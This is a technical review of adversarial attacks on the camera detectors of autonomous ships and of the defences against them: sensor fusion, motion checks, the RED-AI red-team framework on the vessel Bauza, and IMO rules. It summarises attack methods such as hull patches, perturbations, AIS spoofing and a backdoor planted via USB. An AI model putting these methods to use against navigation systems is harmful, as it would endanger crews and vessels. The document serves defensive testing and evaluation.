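The check also raises many false alarms. In the worked example, 600 of the 900 radar contacts are vessels and 300 are false echoes. Without an attack, the camera would miss 30 of the vessels and correctly report nothing at 285 of the false echoes. The check would therefore raise 315 alarms, only about one in ten of them for a vessel. If the camera missed 30% of the vessels, the check would raise 465 alarms, 180 of them for vessels. Requiring the radar contact to persist for several sweeps would remove many of the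 false echoes.

The software also needs limits for distance, field of view and visibility that define when the camera should be able to detect a ship. Radar can detect a ship several miles away, long before it covers enough pixels for YOLO to detect it. Without these limits, the check would raise an alarm for almost every distant ship and in every fog bank.

Reifschneider includes a presence check in the proposed port defence but assumes that the check works, without measuring its detection or false-alarm rate. No published trial has tested a presence check on an autonomous ship against a hidden vessel.

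An alarm doesn't show which sensor is faulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor with the path predicted from earlier observations. If the camera and radar have both followed a boat for five minutes, and the camera then loses it while the radar contact continues on the expected course, the camera is more likely to be wrong. They also propose giving an unreliable sensor less weight and switching to the other one if the problem is severe, but they tested none of these measures.

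### The Plymouth system and its confidence score

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, by members of the Plymouth team that tested Bauza, reports the main maritime experiment on fusion as a defence. Its method, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), compares contacts from the camera, radar and AIS and adjusts the confidence in each one.

The team recorded the camera picture, radar display and AIS information on Bauza between 2022 and 2024. The system puts all three into one image, and three small YOLOv8 models find the camera, radar and AIS contacts in it. Each contact then goes through three checks:

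1. Multisensor validation looks for a matching contact in the other sensors where one would be expected.
2. Position validation checks whether the matching contacts are in the same place. A geometric transformation, called a homography, converts positions on the radar display into approximate positions in the camera picture.
3. Metadata validation compares properties such as the vessel's length in its AIS message and the size of its radar echo. A buoy broadcasting the identity of an oil tanker should fail this check.

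A developer chooses a fixed adjustment, δ, for each check. The final score is

min( max( C + s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + s₃δ₃, 0 ), 1 )

where C is the YOLO model's original confidence, and s is +1 if the contact passes the check and −1 if it fails. The outer functions keep the score between 0 and 1. The paper gives 0.3 as an example of an adjustment. If all three were 0.3, a false contact with a confidence of 0.75 that failed every check would drop to zero.

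The published algorithm differs slightly from this formula because it limits the score after every check. A contact that started at 0.9, passed the first check and failed the other two would get 0.6 from the formula but 0.4 from the algorithm. The adjustments are set by hand rather than derived from measured error rates, so neither result is a probability like those in the worked example.

The system shows the score to a remote operator and does not delete suspicious contacts. On a laptop-class processor with unoptimised code, it took 0.28 seconds per inference, compared with 0.10 for the models alone. That delay would matter little in most encounters at sea.

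Radar and AIS are physically independent sensors, but when YOLO reads both displays from one image, an attacker who can alter that image can create false contacts on more than one display. The team's perturbation attack did this by raising the confidence of the AIS and radar models. Taking contacts directly from the radar's and AIS receiver's data messages would remove this weakness, but it would not stop someone from broadcasting false AIS messages.

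### What the reductions in "loss" measure

The paper reports that loss fell by up to 35% for perturbations and by up to 100% for patches and for spoofing, which creates false AIS or radar contacts. Loss here is the gap between the system's confidence in a contact and the correct value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps.

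| Test | YOLO models alone | DFCR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Perturbation | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One spoofed contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

The baseline is the same YOLO models without the three checks. Every attack was designed to make the models report contacts that did not exist, so the loss under attack is the average squared confidence in a false contact. A 35% reduction is therefore a drop in that squared confidence, not the share of attacks stopped. In the perturbation test, which covered 100 scenes, the average confidence in the false contacts fell from 0.69 to 0.54, still well above the models' detection threshold of 0.3. A typical false contact would therefore have stayed on the operator's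 screen.

JPEG compression did better in this test, reducing the loss to 0.195, but its results varied more from scene to scene. According to the paper, compression can also erase distant boats and buoys, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a small boat. An evolutionary algorithm created the perturbations without using the models' gradients, so the test doesn't show how well DFCR would work against an attacker who knew its rules.

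In the patch tests, the attackers had full access to the camera's YOLO model but did not interfere with radar or AIS. The false contacts had no match in either, and DFCR reduced their scores to zero. Retraining the camera model with 197 patched images lowered the loss only from 0.254 to 0.199 and slightly reduced the model's normal accuracy. This partly addresses the lack of adversarial training tests on a vessel's own images, but it covered only patches that create false objects.

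In the spoofing results, the checks rejected a single false contact completely, but groups of three kept an average confidence of 0.69, even though the paper says that more contacts give the checks more information. One possible reason is that a false AIS contact can match a false radar contact nearby, so that each appears to confirm the other. The loss was smaller with five contacts than with three, but still far larger than with one.

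Fusion also lowered the confidence in some real contacts, although average confidence improved. In the 300-scene test without an attack, the gaps between DFCR's scores and the truth had a range of 0.77, so at least one real contact must have scored 0.23 or less, which is below the detection threshold.

In *Securing our oceans*, a short account of the group's research, Tam concludes that combining radar, cameras and other sensors reduced errors and the risk of deliberate attacks. The experiments support this for fake contacts, but none of them hid a real vessel. When the camera misses a boat, DFCR has no camera score to raise. If the boat also has no AIS, its radar contact may fail the multisensor check and be given a lower confidence score, which would repeat the error in the worked example.

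### Comparing a vessel's label with its motion

A presence check can't detect a wrong label, because the camera and radar both report a vessel. Reifschneider proposes a second check that compares the vessel's motion, measured independently by radar, with how vessels of the labelled type normally move. A "sailing boat" travelling at 35 knots, for example, probably has the wrong label. PercepGuard, an earlier system for cars, made a similar comparison but measured motion from the camera's own bounding boxes, so an attack on the camera could corrupt both the label and the measured motion.

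The check uses the vessel's speed and its closing rate, which is how fast it is getting closer to a protected place. For each type of vessel, Reifschneider set limits that about 5% of ordinary encounters would exceed. Types with too little data shared a limit.

No public recordings of attacks by uncrewed boats were available, so the tests joined real approaches by harmless vessels to simulated attack runs towards a port. The real tracks came from a week of AIS data from the United States coast, used in place of radar. For boats labelled as recreational that began a direct approach within 4 nautical miles, the closing-rate check flagged 94% at 15 knots and 95% at 20 knots. A check based on speed alone flagged about 12%, because many ordinary pleasure boats travel that fast.

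When either check was enough to raise an alarm, 4.9% of harmless encounters (37 of 757) set one off. Recreational craft caused 31 of these 37 false alarms, a rate of 12.3% across their 253 encounters, compared with 1.2% for all other traffic. The false alarm rate would therefore be much higher than 4.9% in a port full of pleasure boats.

Despite its name, the class-motion check detected boats mostly by how fast they were approaching, which can be measured without a camera. When Reifschneider gave every type of vessel the same limits, the closing-rate check still flagged 91% of the direct approaches at 15 knots and 90% at 20 knots.

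**Use on a moving ship.** The limits were designed for a fixed place on shore. On a ship making 15 knots, a moored buoy straight ahead closes at 15 knots and a pleasure boat coming the other way at 10 knots closes at 25, though neither is suspicious. The software would have to subtract the ship's own motion and set new limits based on ordinary encounters between vessels.

The closing-rate check needs at least five minutes of track data, and a ship at 15 knots travels 1.25 nautical miles in that time. Sparse radar updates, broken tracks and the ship's own turns could lengthen the delay.

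The purpose would also change from identifying hostile boats to avoiding collisions. A ship's radar can already calculate how close another vessel will pass, whatever its type, so a class-motion check would be most useful where a wrong label leads to the wrong collision rule. The check could catch a fast motorboat labelled as a sailing boat. It would miss the error in the earlier crossing example, a sailing boat labelled as a motorboat, if the boat were moving at 6 knots, which is a normal speed for a motorboat.

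### Limits of the other sensors

**Small objects.** A presence check that starts with radar can't raise an alarm for something the radar misses, such as a kayak or debris lost in clutter. Tracking software also usually masks out the shore, and an imprecise mask can remove boats near a dock. In *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels*, Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025) describe kayaks as a particular challenge for an autonomous vessel for this reason. They used lidar to map the dock more precisely, which improved tracking close to shore.

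Small craft are not generally required to carry AIS, so a missing signal is only weak evidence that no boat is there. Vessel names and types in AIS are usually entered by hand, and Reifschneider notes that these entries are unreliable and sometimes deliberately false. An AIS position without a radar echo should raise suspicion if radar would normally detect a vessel of that size. But false AIS data can also match a fabricated object in the camera image, so the software shouldn't treat agreement between AIS and the camera alone as proof that the object is real.

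Every check described here depends on matching each camera box to the right radar or AIS contact. NavEYE does this on a ship by comparing each contact's direction and distance. Liu and colleagues tested it near Zhoushan, China, using a YOLO11 detector and settings chosen separately for each type of waterway.

| Waterway | NavEYE | Direction only | Coordinate projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 96.5% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
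| Narrow channel | 74.9% | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| Port or anchorage | 80.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |

The figures are the share of known pairs that each method matched correctly. Even NavEYE failed to match about a quarter of the pairs in narrow channels. An unmatched pair can cause a false alarm. A wrong match can lead the software to treat a nearby boat as confirmed by the camera when the camera has detected a different boat behind it.

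Distance is hard to judge from a single camera. NavEYE estimates it from how high a box sits in the picture, since nearer boats appear lower. With the camera from the earlier calculation mounted 12.5 metres above the water, only about 5 pixels separate a boat at one nautical mile from one at two. If the ship pitches by one degree, the scene shifts by about 26 pixels. Software that doesn't correct for this could easily confuse two boats in the same direction.

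**Objects that only the camera reports.** Rejecting every object without a radar echo would block many nonexistent ships, but it would also remove real swimmers and kayaks. With the starting odds and camera error rates from the worked example, a camera report alone raises the probability that an object is real to 68%. If radar normally detects 90% of large ships and gives false contacts 5% of the time, the lack of an echo lowers that probability to 18% for a supposed large ship. If radar detects only 20% of kayaks, the probability for a supposed kayak falls only to 64%.

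The software can therefore reject a false tanker detection much more confidently than a false kayak detection. It could keep a small unconfirmed object on the map and look for it again at closer range, but an attacker could then use false objects to slow the ship. A thermal camera would add another view, but the earlier patch attacks on combined visible and infrared detectors suggest that it isn't a fully independent check if a similar network interprets its images.

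## Measuring the danger to navigation and testing before use

The danger from an attack depends on how the whole ship responds, because radar and AIS can make up for some of the camera's errors. mAP50 measures only the camera's detections, one frame at a time. Suppose a detector finds a boat in every frame of 100 recorded encounters, each 100 frames long. One attack makes it miss the boat in ten scattered frames of every encounter. Another makes it miss the boat in every frame of ten encounters and in none of the rest. Each attack removes 1,000 of the 10,000 detections, so recall drops to 90% and mAP50 falls by roughly the same amount. But the ship would still track every boat under the first attack, while its camera would never report ten of them under the second.

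### From a missed box to a late turn

Tracking software usually waits for several detections before it starts a track, so that a single false detection doesn't reach the route planner. Suppose it needs three detections in five frames, and each frame is an independent trial. A detector that finds a boat in 95% of frames will meet that condition 99.9% of the time. If an attack cuts the detection rate to 71%, the detector will still meet it 85% of the time, and if it fails, it may succeed over the next few frames. The tracker keeps an existing track through short gaps in detection but deletes it if a gap lasts too long.

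The planner uses the track to calculate how close the two vessels will pass. If r is the boat's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, the time and distance of the closest approach are

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + v · t|

If a boat is 1,500 metres ahead and 200 metres to one side, closing at 20 knots (10.3 metres per second) parallel to the ship's course, it will pass 200 metres away in 146 seconds. The planner turns or slows the ship if the passing distance and the time until then are both below set limits.

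An attack that hides the boat only briefly can still upset this calculation. When the tracker loses a boat and starts a new track, it must re-estimate v from a few imprecise positions. A sideways error of 1 metre per second would change the predicted passing distance from 200 metres to about 54 or 344 metres, depending on the direction of the error. The planner might then turn the ship unnecessarily, or hold course when it should give way.

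False boxes that flicker around the picture seldom become tracks, but one that stays in the same place probably will. The collision regulations treat an approaching vessel as a collision risk if its compass bearing barely changes. A universal perturbation that always created a box in the same spot in the picture would produce a steady bearing for as long as the ship held its heading. Whether the planner reacted would then depend on the software's distance estimate.

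### Two worked examples

**Thirty seconds without a detection.** A ship at 15 knots meets a boat coming the other way at 5 knots, so they close at 20 knots. If the camera doesn't detect the boat for 30 seconds, the distance between them shrinks by

20 × 1,852 / 3,600 × 30 ≈ 309 metres.

The same gap is more dangerous at short range. At one nautical mile the vessels are 180 seconds apart, and the gap takes up a sixth of that time. At 630 metres, where the 10-metre boat in the earlier calculation spans one grid cell, they are 61 seconds apart and the gap takes up half of that time.

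The chance that a detector misses a boat in ten consecutive frames depends on whether the misses are independent. In Reifschneider's tests, hull patches hid at most 29% of the boats. If a detector misses a boat in 29% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.29¹⁰, or about 1 in 240,000. If the same flaw affects all ten frames, so that the detector misses the boat in either all of them or none, the chance is 29%.

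Real video falls between these extremes. If r is the chance that a miss is followed by another in the next frame, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.29 × r⁹.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 29% (independent frames) | 0.0004% |
| 60% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 26% |
| 100% (one shared flaw) | 29% |

Reifschneider tested separate pictures, so the 29% could mean that a patch hides some boats throughout their approach, or that it hides every boat some of the time. The first would be much more dangerous. A patch stays on the hull from frame to frame, so the lower rows of the table are probably more realistic.

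Ten frames also last only a sixth of a second on Bauza's camera, during which two vessels closing at 20 knots come 1.7 metres closer. A 30-second gap in detection at that frame rate requires 1,800 misses in a row, which a persistent flaw could cause but independent misses practically never would.

### Measures that describe the danger

Four measures would show much more about the risk of a collision than mAP50 does.

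| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Range at first detection | Distance to the other vessel when the software first confirms a track of it |
| Longest gap | Longest time without a detection while the vessel is close enough for the camera to detect it |
| False manoeuvres | Turns, stops or changes of speed per hour in response to objects that don't exist |
| Time left to act | Time until the vessels meet, minus the time the ship needs to get clear |

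For two vessels on a collision course, the last measure is

time left = R / v − m

where R is the distance at which the ship has a usable track, v is the closing speed and m is the time the ship needs for its avoiding manoeuvre. Suppose m is 45 seconds. With a track at 630 metres and a closing speed of 20 knots, the ship has 16 seconds to spare. If an attack delays the track by 30 seconds, the result is −14 seconds, which means the ship can no longer get clear by its own manoeuvre. The value of m should come from the ship's own trials, because a large cargo ship needs far longer than a small survey vessel.

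Testers should calculate all four measures for the whole ship as well as for the camera alone, because a long gap in the camera's detections matters less if radar is still tracking the object. They should count false manoeuvres separately because a ship that stops for every doubtful object could score well on the other three measures and still be a hazard in a busy channel.

Some maritime studies report results related to these measures. Reifschneider counted false alarms in harmless encounters, but a false alarm in a port differs from a turn at sea. Larsen and Mathiassen's tracking scores include lost tracks, but they combine several kinds of error and were measured without an attack. Lee and Lee's poisoning study reports a long run of wrong labels rather than a gap in detection. The two transfer studies on ship images report mAP50 or accuracy, neither of which can be converted into seconds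 or metres.

The Plymouth backdoor test ended in a collision, the outcome these measures are meant to predict. Walter and colleagues write that the printed trigger worked "even from a significant distance", and that larger patterns worked from further away. They give no distances, so readers cannot calculate how much time the craft had left before the collision. They list the sun's position, sea conditions and reflections on the water among the effects that still need measuring.

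### A red-team checklist tried on a real vessel

In red teaming, testers look for weaknesses by acting as attackers. The Plymouth team organised its tests of Bauza around a framework called RED-AI, which Walter and colleagues published in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in September 2024. Its checklist has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The testers and the system's owner agree on goals, limits, access and how to disclose any weaknesses. They also choose between testing the vessel itself, a physical copy or a simulation.
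2. **Information gathering and threat modelling.** The testers list the sensors, software versions and training data, and find out who trained the model. They check whether the system cleans its inputs, reveals its confidence scores or has a second sensor to fall back on.
3. **Evaluation.** They examine the model's whole life, from data collection to disposal. They then try to fool it, poison it, copy it or extract information about its training data, and rank the attacks by likelihood and impact.
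4. **Reporting and mitigation.** They report the weaknesses, possible fixes, their own assumptions and anything they could not test fully.
5. **Validation and retesting.** They test again after the owner has made changes, and periodically as new attacks appear.

The team applied the checklist to Bauza's dropout protection module, the software that takes over when the satellite link fails. They worked in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory for testing ships' equipment.

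The team also found several weaknesses in how the developers had built and managed the software. Some common programming libraries had known security flaws, including two rated critical, although updates would fix most of them and most would not affect the finished detector. The marine station's software records did not include the module, so staff might miss future updates. The team found no policy or risk assessment for adversarial attacks. They planted the backdoor with a program on a USB device, and the antivirus software in Windows 11 did not detect it.

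A vessel under way can give an attacker more feedback than the earlier discussion suggested. While the link to shore is working, Bauza sends its detector's labels and probabilities over it, and someone who intercepted and decoded them could use them to improve an attack. When the link is down, the vessel stops if the detector reports an object, so its movements also reveal some of the detector's output. The team still considered it unlikely that anyone would copy the model by sending it large numbers of images at sea, but did not test this.

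One trial on a prototype with no defences is weak evidence for Walter and colleagues' claim that the RED-AI framework is "highly effective". Almost any competent security test would have found a vulnerability, and the study did not compare RED-AI with another method. The University of Plymouth also operated the vessel, so the test was not independent. The published account leaves out the reporting and retesting stages, so it doesn't show whether any fixes worked.

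The checklist also lacks a pass mark. It calls for "relevant threat metrics" without naming any, so two teams could follow every stage and disagree about whether the same ship was safe. The four measures above could serve as these metrics, with limits set before testing begins.

Bauza's detector is part of a system that includes an operator and a control centre on shore. Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025) extended the assessment to that wider system in *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*. They ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, on real AI software, remote operating centres and autonomous vessels. This wider scope matters because a conventional attack can make an attack on the detector more harmful. On Bauza, for example, anyone who could cut the satellite link could choose when the vessel relied on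 the detector. The team combined the results of separate tests into one case study, which shows how several weaknesses could lead to an accident, not that the whole sequence took place.

### What the MASS Code requires of a camera

The main international rules for these ships are in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is deliberately neutral about technology and does not mention cameras, machine learning or adversarial attacks. It sets goals, and the developer and the flag state (the country that registers the ship) agree on how to show that the ship meets them.

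Several provisions could still apply to an attack on a camera.

| Subject | Provision | Relevance to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The system should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation | Covers a camera the ship relies on, but sets no detection range |
| Collision avoidance | Decisions should be timely and should not create another intolerable risk | Covers late turns and false manoeuvres, but sets no time limit |
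| Risk assessment | It should cover cyber incidents, and safeguards should allow for events that affect several systems at once | Could cover an attack that defeats two cameras or networks together |
| Access control | The ship should have means to detect cyber intrusion or interference | Covers a tampered video feed, but probably not a painted hull |
| Test plan | It should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs | Could include adversarial images |

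The last provision comes closest to requiring an adversarial test. But a developer could interpret "unexpected input" to mean a blank frame, a frozen picture or a disconnected camera, and test only those. An adversarial image is harder to handle than these because it has the normal format, arrives on time and may look like an ordinary view of the sea.

A similar problem affects the rule that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design limits. A ship can measure visibility or wave height and compare it with a limit. An attack may leave nothing comparable to measure, because the detector can give the same output as it would for an empty sea.

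Other provisions would make an adversarial test more useful if a flag state required one. IMO recommends against replacing full-scale testing with simulation, and recommends that developers test the robustness of software throughout its life. Ships should have an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect security or stability. Retraining the detector could count as a major modification, although the Code doesn't mention this. Ships should store data for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, which could help investigators work out whether the camera had missed a vessel.

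**Legal force.** The Code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" rather than "must". It applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), and IMO invites governments to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. It excludes warships and government ships in non-commercial service, so it probably would not apply to Bauza, the Royal Navy's experimental vessel.

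According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a working group was due to meet in December 2026 to start planning a trial period for the Code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, a flag state that wants adversarial testing can include it in the criteria it agrees with the developer.

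Autonomous ships must still follow the binding rules in SOLAS and the collision regulations. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. This duty applies whatever causes a camera to miss a boat, but the rule contains no method for testing a detector.

IMO is also changing the radio system used for the sensor checks in the previous section. At the session where it adopted the Code, IMO approved the VHF data exchange system (VDES) as an alternative to AIS, with rules expected to enter into force on 1 January 2028. IMO says VDES adds authentication to make false broadcasts more difficult. This could make it harder for an attacker to back up a false object in the camera image with a matching radio signal, but it would not help with small craft that broadcast nothing.

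**Class rules and other standards.** Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The Code refers to three requirements from their international association, IACS. UR E22 covers computer-based systems, UR E26 covers the cyber resilience of ships, and UR E27 covers the cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment. These references are in footnotes to the passages on software and connectivity, not the one on situational awareness.

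Other footnotes list standards for functional safety, software quality and navigation equipment, but none has AI or machine learning in its title. A footnote in a voluntary code does not make a standard binding, although a classification society or flag state may require the standard separately. RED-AI recommends checking a system against the machine-learning security principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which deal with AI directly but are guidance rather than law.

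### A test that avoids the known flaws

With no adversarial test in the Code, a developer or flag state would have to design one. The weaknesses of the published experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Record complete encounters with the ship's own camera, radar and AIS in calm, moderate and rough seas. Start each recording before the other vessel is large enough to detect, so that it covers the full range of distances.
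2. Run the ship's complete software on the unaltered recordings, with the confidence threshold it will use in service, and calculate the navigation measures.
3. Repeat the run with random noise as strong as the planned perturbation. For a hull patch, use an ordinary painted panel of the same size.
4. Attack the detector with perturbations from two surrogates of the same design, one trained on the detector's own images and the other on entirely different ones. Add a third surrogate that does not start from the same public weights.
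5. Run a white-box attack by someone who knows every defence on the ship and tries to defeat the filters, monitors and sensor checks along with the detector.
6. Report the results separately for each sea state and for small, medium and large objects, measured in pixels.

The third step separates the effect of the attack from that of ordinary image damage, which neither maritime transfer study did. Suppose the ship first detects a boat at 900 metres in the clean recording, 880 metres with random noise and 600 metres under attack. The attack then accounts for 280 of the 300 metres lost, which means 27 seconds less warning at a closing speed of 20 knots.

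Comparing two surrogate models that differ only in whether they were trained on the detector's training images would show how much an attacker gains from having those images. Manasut and colleagues could not isolate this effect. The white-box attack, which uses the detector's weights, gives the most cautious result. A developer who reports only transferred attacks assumes that nobody will obtain those weights.

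Object size needs to be measured in pixels because a large ship far away can be as hard to detect as a small boat nearby. The smallest group should include objects only a few pixels wide, which Reifschneider's patch test and the ABOships-PLUS dataset left out. The sea states matter because waves can hide a low boat and make the camera pitch. Still images, like those in the weather benchmark, cannot show how these effects change over time.

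The test should count encounters rather than frames, because neighbouring frames tend to fail together. If the ship passes 60 independent encounters without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure. With three sizes of object and three sea states, 60 encounters for each combination would require 540 recordings. Testers can reuse the recordings for every digital attack, because they add the perturbation afterwards. This also makes comparisons between attacks fairer, because the boat, light and waves are identical each time.

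Recorded video does not change with the ship's decisions. If the planner orders a turn after 40 seconds, the rest of the recording still shows the view from the old course. Testers can therefore use recordings to measure the range at first detection and any gaps in detection before the turn, but not to determine whether the turn would have avoided a collision or led to another danger. For that, they need a simulator in which the picture changes with the ship's course, followed by trials at sea.

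Sea trials are also the only way to test a real patch on a real hull, with spray on the lens and the boat rolling. Far fewer trials than recordings are needed, because the trials mainly serve to check whether the digital results hold at sea. Using a smaller craft, as the Plymouth team did, makes the trials safer. But a small craft turns and stops faster than a cargo ship, so the testers must recalculate the time left to act using the larger ship's manoeuvring data.
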